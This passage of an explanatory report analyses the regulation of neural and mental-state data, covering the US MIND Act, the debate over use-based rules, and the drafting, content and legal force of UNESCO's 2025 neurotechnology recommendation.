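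The FTC would have to consider which uses of neural data to prohibit even when a person consents, and what should happen to the data when a company is sold or goes bankrupt. It would also consider separate, conspicuous consent for using the data to develop computational models of the brain, which is directly relevant to what Interaxon did. Its report would propose penalties for misuse and incentives, such as tax credits and faster regulatory approval, for responsible companies.

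Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) explains that the bill would create no new regulatory scheme. The senators' press release therefore overstates the bill when it describes it as "establishing a federal standard". The headband maker could go on sharing recordings until Congress or the FTC acted on the report.

The study would cover more than most neural data laws do. Besides measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems, it would include "other related data", meaning biometric, physiological or behavioural information that could be used to infer a mental state or neurological condition. The bill's examples include heart rate variability, eye movements, voice, facial expressions and sleep patterns. The study could therefore cover a smartwatch maker that never records nerve signals.

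Only federal agencies would face binding limits. The White House science office would have 180 days after the FTC's report to draft guidance on agencies' use of neurotechnology, and the budget office would have another 60 days to make it binding. A year after that, agencies could no longer buy or operate neurotechnology that processes neural data in ways the guidance forbids. If each step took the full time allowed, the ban would begin about two years and eight months after enactment. The ban would not cover "other related data", so an agency could still use a camera that infers stress from people's faces.

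The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*, a legislative tracker, lists no action after that. In May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to advance in an election year. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

No public endorsement of the MIND Act by Genser or the Neurorights Foundation has surfaced. The only outside supporter quoted in the press release is Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, though he preferred a comprehensive privacy law. The Foundation lists the senators' letter among its US activities but not the bill. But the page may predate the bill, since it describes a Montana law as due to take effect on 1 October 2025.

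Another federal bill could undo some of the Foundation's work in the states. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would override most state privacy laws, block private class actions, and make the FTC and state attorneys general the main enforcers of national privacy rules, MLex reported. Colorado and California protect neural data through general privacy laws, the kind the bill would largely displace. The bill is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413*, and the FTC has taken no formal position on it.

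### Where data comes from and how companies use it

The state laws protect neural data because it comes from the nervous system. Two scholars criticised that approach in October 2026. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) accepts that such rules are necessary but calls them "far from sufficient", because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He wants lawmakers to rethink how they regulate personal data in general. He also objects that many definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system, though Genser's survey includes it.

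José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center is more concerned about research. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), he argues that rules based on use would protect people without halting science. At present, a laboratory that shares brain scans may face a different definition of neural data in each state, even if nobody intends to use the scans against the people scanned.

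Muñoz starts with the Chilean ruling against Emotiv, a case in which he contributed to a brief for the former senator. Emotiv's policy let it keep the former senator's brain recordings and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved, and he had to pay for a different licence to see them himself. The former senator could have made much the same complaint about recordings of his heartbeat.

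The objection matters because a law limited to neural data would restrict the maker of the sleep headband but not a rival whose ring inferred anxiety and poor sleep from heart rate. The rival could sell the same conclusions to an insurer unless another privacy rule stopped it.

Neither Genser nor the Foundation appears to have answered Solove or Muñoz directly. But Genser and colleagues warned in 2024 that recordings made to measure attention could later reveal brain diseases. This risk is a good argument for strict rules on collecting and keeping brain recordings, because lawmakers cannot ban a use before someone has thought of it. It does not justify leaving other data unregulated, since years of voice or heart-rate recordings may also reveal more as software improves.

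Lawyers who advise companies also tend to discuss how brain data is used. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) interprets the bill as an attempt to explore regulating worrying uses, such as manipulation and discrimination, while leaving the many beneficial ones alone. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that some people would let the industry regulate itself, but the firm found no major provider that explicitly prohibits using its devices' output in decisions about jobs or insurance. Even if a company states that its focus score is not a medical diagnosis, an employer can still ask a worker for the score.

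## UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, 2023 to 2026

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, agreed on a recommendation that covers both the sleep headband and the rival ring. Its principles apply to any data from which someone can infer a mental state, whether or not the data came from the nervous system. But the recommendation is not legally binding, so it would not stop either company from selling what it learned about its customers. The Neurorights Foundation says its advice improved the text.

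### Two years of drafting

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, ordered the recommendation in November 2023 for its next session in 2025. The director-general, Audrey Azoulay, convened 24 experts, who met in Paris in April 2024 to start work, according to Yonah in the *Observer* (2024). The French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American law professor Nita Farahany led the group. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who had proposed four new mental rights in 2017, were also members. Yonah's partial list of members does not include Genser or Yuste.

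UNESCO consulted the public in mid-2024 and received more than 8,000 contributions, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. Governments then commented on UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) and, in May 2025, negotiated its wording.

Lennon (2025), in *Mind over machine*, reported that delegates in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, formally adopted the text on 5 November. A brochure from the UNESCO national commissions of Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom gives the date as 11 November. A committee of the conference probably approved the text before the full conference did. That would explain why *Setting the boundaries* (2025), by the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, refers to a "final step towards adopting" it. The recommendation entered into force on 12 November, according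 to Smedley (2025).

### What the states agreed

In the brochure, neurotechnology means devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, from EEG headbands to deep brain stimulation implants. Neural data reveal the nervous system's structure, activity or function. The recommendation also covers measurements such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance when someone can use them to infer a mental state.

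Several provisions changed between the first draft and the adopted text:

| Subject | First draft, 2024 | Adopted text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Neural data and other biometric data used to infer mental states | Neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow such inferences |
| Sharing data | Explicit opt-in | Explicit opt-in or a legal basis |
| Surveillance of mental states | Governments should prohibit it | Governments should prevent "arbitrary and/or unlawful" surveillance |
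| Workplace | Voluntary, with explicit consent and a right to opt out | The same, plus joint decisions with workers and their collectives |
| Healthy children | No specific bar on enhancing performance | No enhancement of performance without a therapeutic purpose |

The new rule on sharing is weaker than the old one. In European data protection law, for example, consent is one of several legal bases for using personal data. A headband maker with another basis in its national law could share recordings without the wearer's consent and still comply with the recommendation.

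The change on surveillance could matter even more. The new wording echoes the privacy article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. The experts' first draft lacked that qualification, so it was closer to the covenant's absolute protection of thought. The Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee had not chosen between the two articles, but UNESCO's members seem to have favoured the one on privacy.

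The recommendation's rules for the workplace were stricter. For example, a haulage company that wanted its drivers to wear headsets that detect fatigue would have to consult the drivers and their union and decide with them. Each driver could refuse or withdraw at any time, and the company could not collect data outside working hours. To give the recordings to an outside insurer, it would need both a legal basis and the driver's explicit approval, whereas the general rule on sharing requires only one of the two.

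Schools could use neurotechnology to help pupils with learning difficulties if scientists had shown that it worked, but could not give healthy children headsets simply to raise their test scores. States should oversee neurotechnology in schools to address risks such as dependency or loss of skills, and let pupils decide freely whether to take part.

For consumer products, UNESCO wants states to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next. It also wants them to restrict the use of neural data for nudging, which means steering people's choices without their noticing, and to ban marketing to people while they sleep. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025) treats advertising in dreams as speculative. The recommendation also addresses the more immediate concern of offering access to a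 service in exchange for brain data.

The first draft was cautious about AI training, the practice for which journalists criticised the headband maker Interaxon. States were only to "consider specific guidelines", including procedures for consent.

Dafna Feinholz, a senior UNESCO ethics official, told Lennon that buyers should be able to seek redress even if they do not understand the device. She compared them to a diner who falls ill after eating spaghetti carbonara and can complain without knowing how to cook it.

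### What a government has to do

UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to submit an adopted recommendation to its competent authorities, meaning the bodies that can legislate or regulate on the subject, within a year of the end of the session. For the neurotechnology recommendation, that period ended in November 2026. Each state must also report to UNESCO on what it has done, usually every four years.

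Neither duty requires a state to change its law. A government could report that its privacy law was already good enough, and UNESCO could not penalise it. The brochure makes the recommendation sound stricter by listing things that states "shall" do and saying that the recommendation "prohibits" coercion.

The text could still have legal effects. In Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the law firm Covington suggests that regulators could cite it as persuasive authority when they enforce existing privacy law. The firm also says it could be a starting point for binding rules, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. However, the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted that recommendation, so UNESCO's final text could have influenced only the later amendments.

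### The Foundation's claim

The Neurorights Foundation says its submissions to UNESCO and consultations with it led to a "more carefully scoped and scientifically-grounded" draft. This claim cannot be confirmed because no copy of the submissions has surfaced, nor has any statement by Genser about what he asked UNESCO to change, and no one outside the Foundation appears to have credited it with a revision.

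The drafts offer only limited support for the Foundation's phrase "more carefully scoped". If the phrase means narrower, the adopted text suggests the opposite. The first draft covered "cognitive biometric data", which combined neural data with other bodily and behavioural measurements used to infer mental states. The adopted text refers more broadly to "non-neural data", which could include a person's writing. The Foundation may plausibly have meant instead that the categories became clearer.

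The evidence of influence is stronger on science, but others asked for the same thing. In comments marked "unofficial", Bulgaria (2024) complained that the definition of neurotechnology was broad enough to include questionnaires, and asked whether police tasers counted. It also wanted to replace "evidence-based", which doctors associate with clinical trials, with "science-based". That term now comes first in the brochure's list of the recommendation's main features. Bulgaria also asked for more on enhancement, and the adopted text has more detailed rules on it. This overlap makes it hard to credit the changes to any one contributor, including Bulgaria.

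The Foundation could also be referring to a revision made during 2024, before governments commented. *Cognitive frontiers* quotes a draft from that year in which neural and related data "provide deep insights into the pre-behavioural processes" behind mental states. In the version that Bulgaria discussed, the data "can be processed and analysed" to provide such insights, and the word "pre-behavioural" does not appear. If the wording in *Cognitive frontiers* came first, the experts made the scientific claim more cautious. The Foundation or any other respondent to the consultation might have suggested the change.

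### Ethics or human rights law

In their 2022 study, Genser and his co-authors criticised an earlier report by UNESCO's bioethics committee for not being based on binding law. The committee had warned about the commercial use of neural data and the dangers of such data under undemocratic governments. Genser wanted UNESCO to start from what treaties already require.

Two years later Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, made a similar complaint about the new draft. Its *GPD responds to consultation on the first draft of UNESCO Recommendation* (2024) asked UNESCO to base the text on human rights law and to distinguish clearly between rights and ethical considerations. The distinction matters because a government may have a legal duty to respect a right but can treat ethical guidance as advice. But the organisation opposed new "neurorights", which it thought could weaken existing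 protections.

The adopted text partly addresses Genser's complaint. The brochure describes it as based on the UN Charter and international human rights law. The first draft had a similar basis, and its preamble listed six of the seven treaties Genser had studied. The preamble left out the torture convention, although a later passage on courts mentioned freedom from torture. It also cited two Human Rights Council resolutions on digital technology and privacy, but not the Council's 2022 resolution on neurotechnology.

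However, the experts did not tie each recommendation in that draft to a treaty article. If an employer scanned workers without consulting them, the workers could not tell from the draft whether the employer had violated their rights or only ignored good advice. Genser had asked the treaty committees for this kind of detail, and UNESCO cannot interpret the treaties on the committees' behalf.

The drafters listed cognitive liberty and privacy among their principles but declared no new rights. Neither UNESCO nor the drafters appear to have replied publicly to Global Partners Digital or Bulgaria, so the revisions are the closest thing to a response.

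### A common principle without a common test

Since adoption, the most detailed criticism has concerned how governments would apply the text. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines a job applicant whom a computer system labels emotionally unstable. The system might have used signals from a wearable device or the applicant's old online posts, but the employer receives the same label either way. Horiuchi reads the recommendation as supporting the same ethical principles in both cases.

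He objects that UNESCO does not specify exactly when a system falls under those principles. It recommends stricter rules for riskier uses but does not set the levels. He would add some duties when a company sets out to collect data for judging someone's mental state, more when it produces the judgement, and more again when someone acts on it. Because it is invasive, a brain implant could still face stricter rules than a text-analysis program.

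Horiuchi also warns lawmakers against treating such judgements as facts about the mind. In one study he cites, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own answers, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between people. Newer models may do better, but an employer could reject an applicant because of a guess whether or not it is accurate.

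UNESCO reasonably left the levels to governments, since its 194 members have very different legal systems. But a government that wants to do little can choose a weak test and still say that it follows the recommendation.

### 2026 and the American withdrawal

Professional groups have been quicker than legislatures to use UNESCO's recommendation. Researchers checked their findings against it and other standards when writing *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*. A European charter for responsible neurotechnology also aligns with it, according to the European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology*, and the charter's supporters are launching a "Seal of Trust". UNESCO has promised governments tools for assessing their readiness and a technology's possible effects. No national law is known to draw on the recommendation so far.

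The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took a different approach in its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. The opening refers generally to recent policy documents without naming UNESCO's. The group considers a narrow focus on data governance inadequate and wants regulators to examine the whole system through which companies collect and reuse brain data, including devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices. UNESCO's text also covers the full life of a device, from design to disposal, but many of its safeguards still depend on individual consent.

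The recommendation will soon lose its limited formal standing in the United States. The country rejoined UNESCO in 2023, a few months before the General Conference ordered the text. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would leave again, citing UNESCO's social and cultural agenda and its admission of Palestine as a member. Under UNESCO's constitution, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States was still a member when the states adopted the recommendation and when the one-year period for submitting it to national authorities ended. After it leaves, it will not have to report on what it has done to implement the recommendation.

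American lawmakers can still borrow from the text. The MIND Act, which senators introduced five weeks before the vote in Samarkand, would also have the FTC look beyond neural data. The bill's examples closely resemble measurements that UNESCO's experts listed in their 2024 draft, but there is no evidence that the senators took them from UNESCO. The administration is leaving the agency and is unlikely to cite the recommendation as a reason to act.
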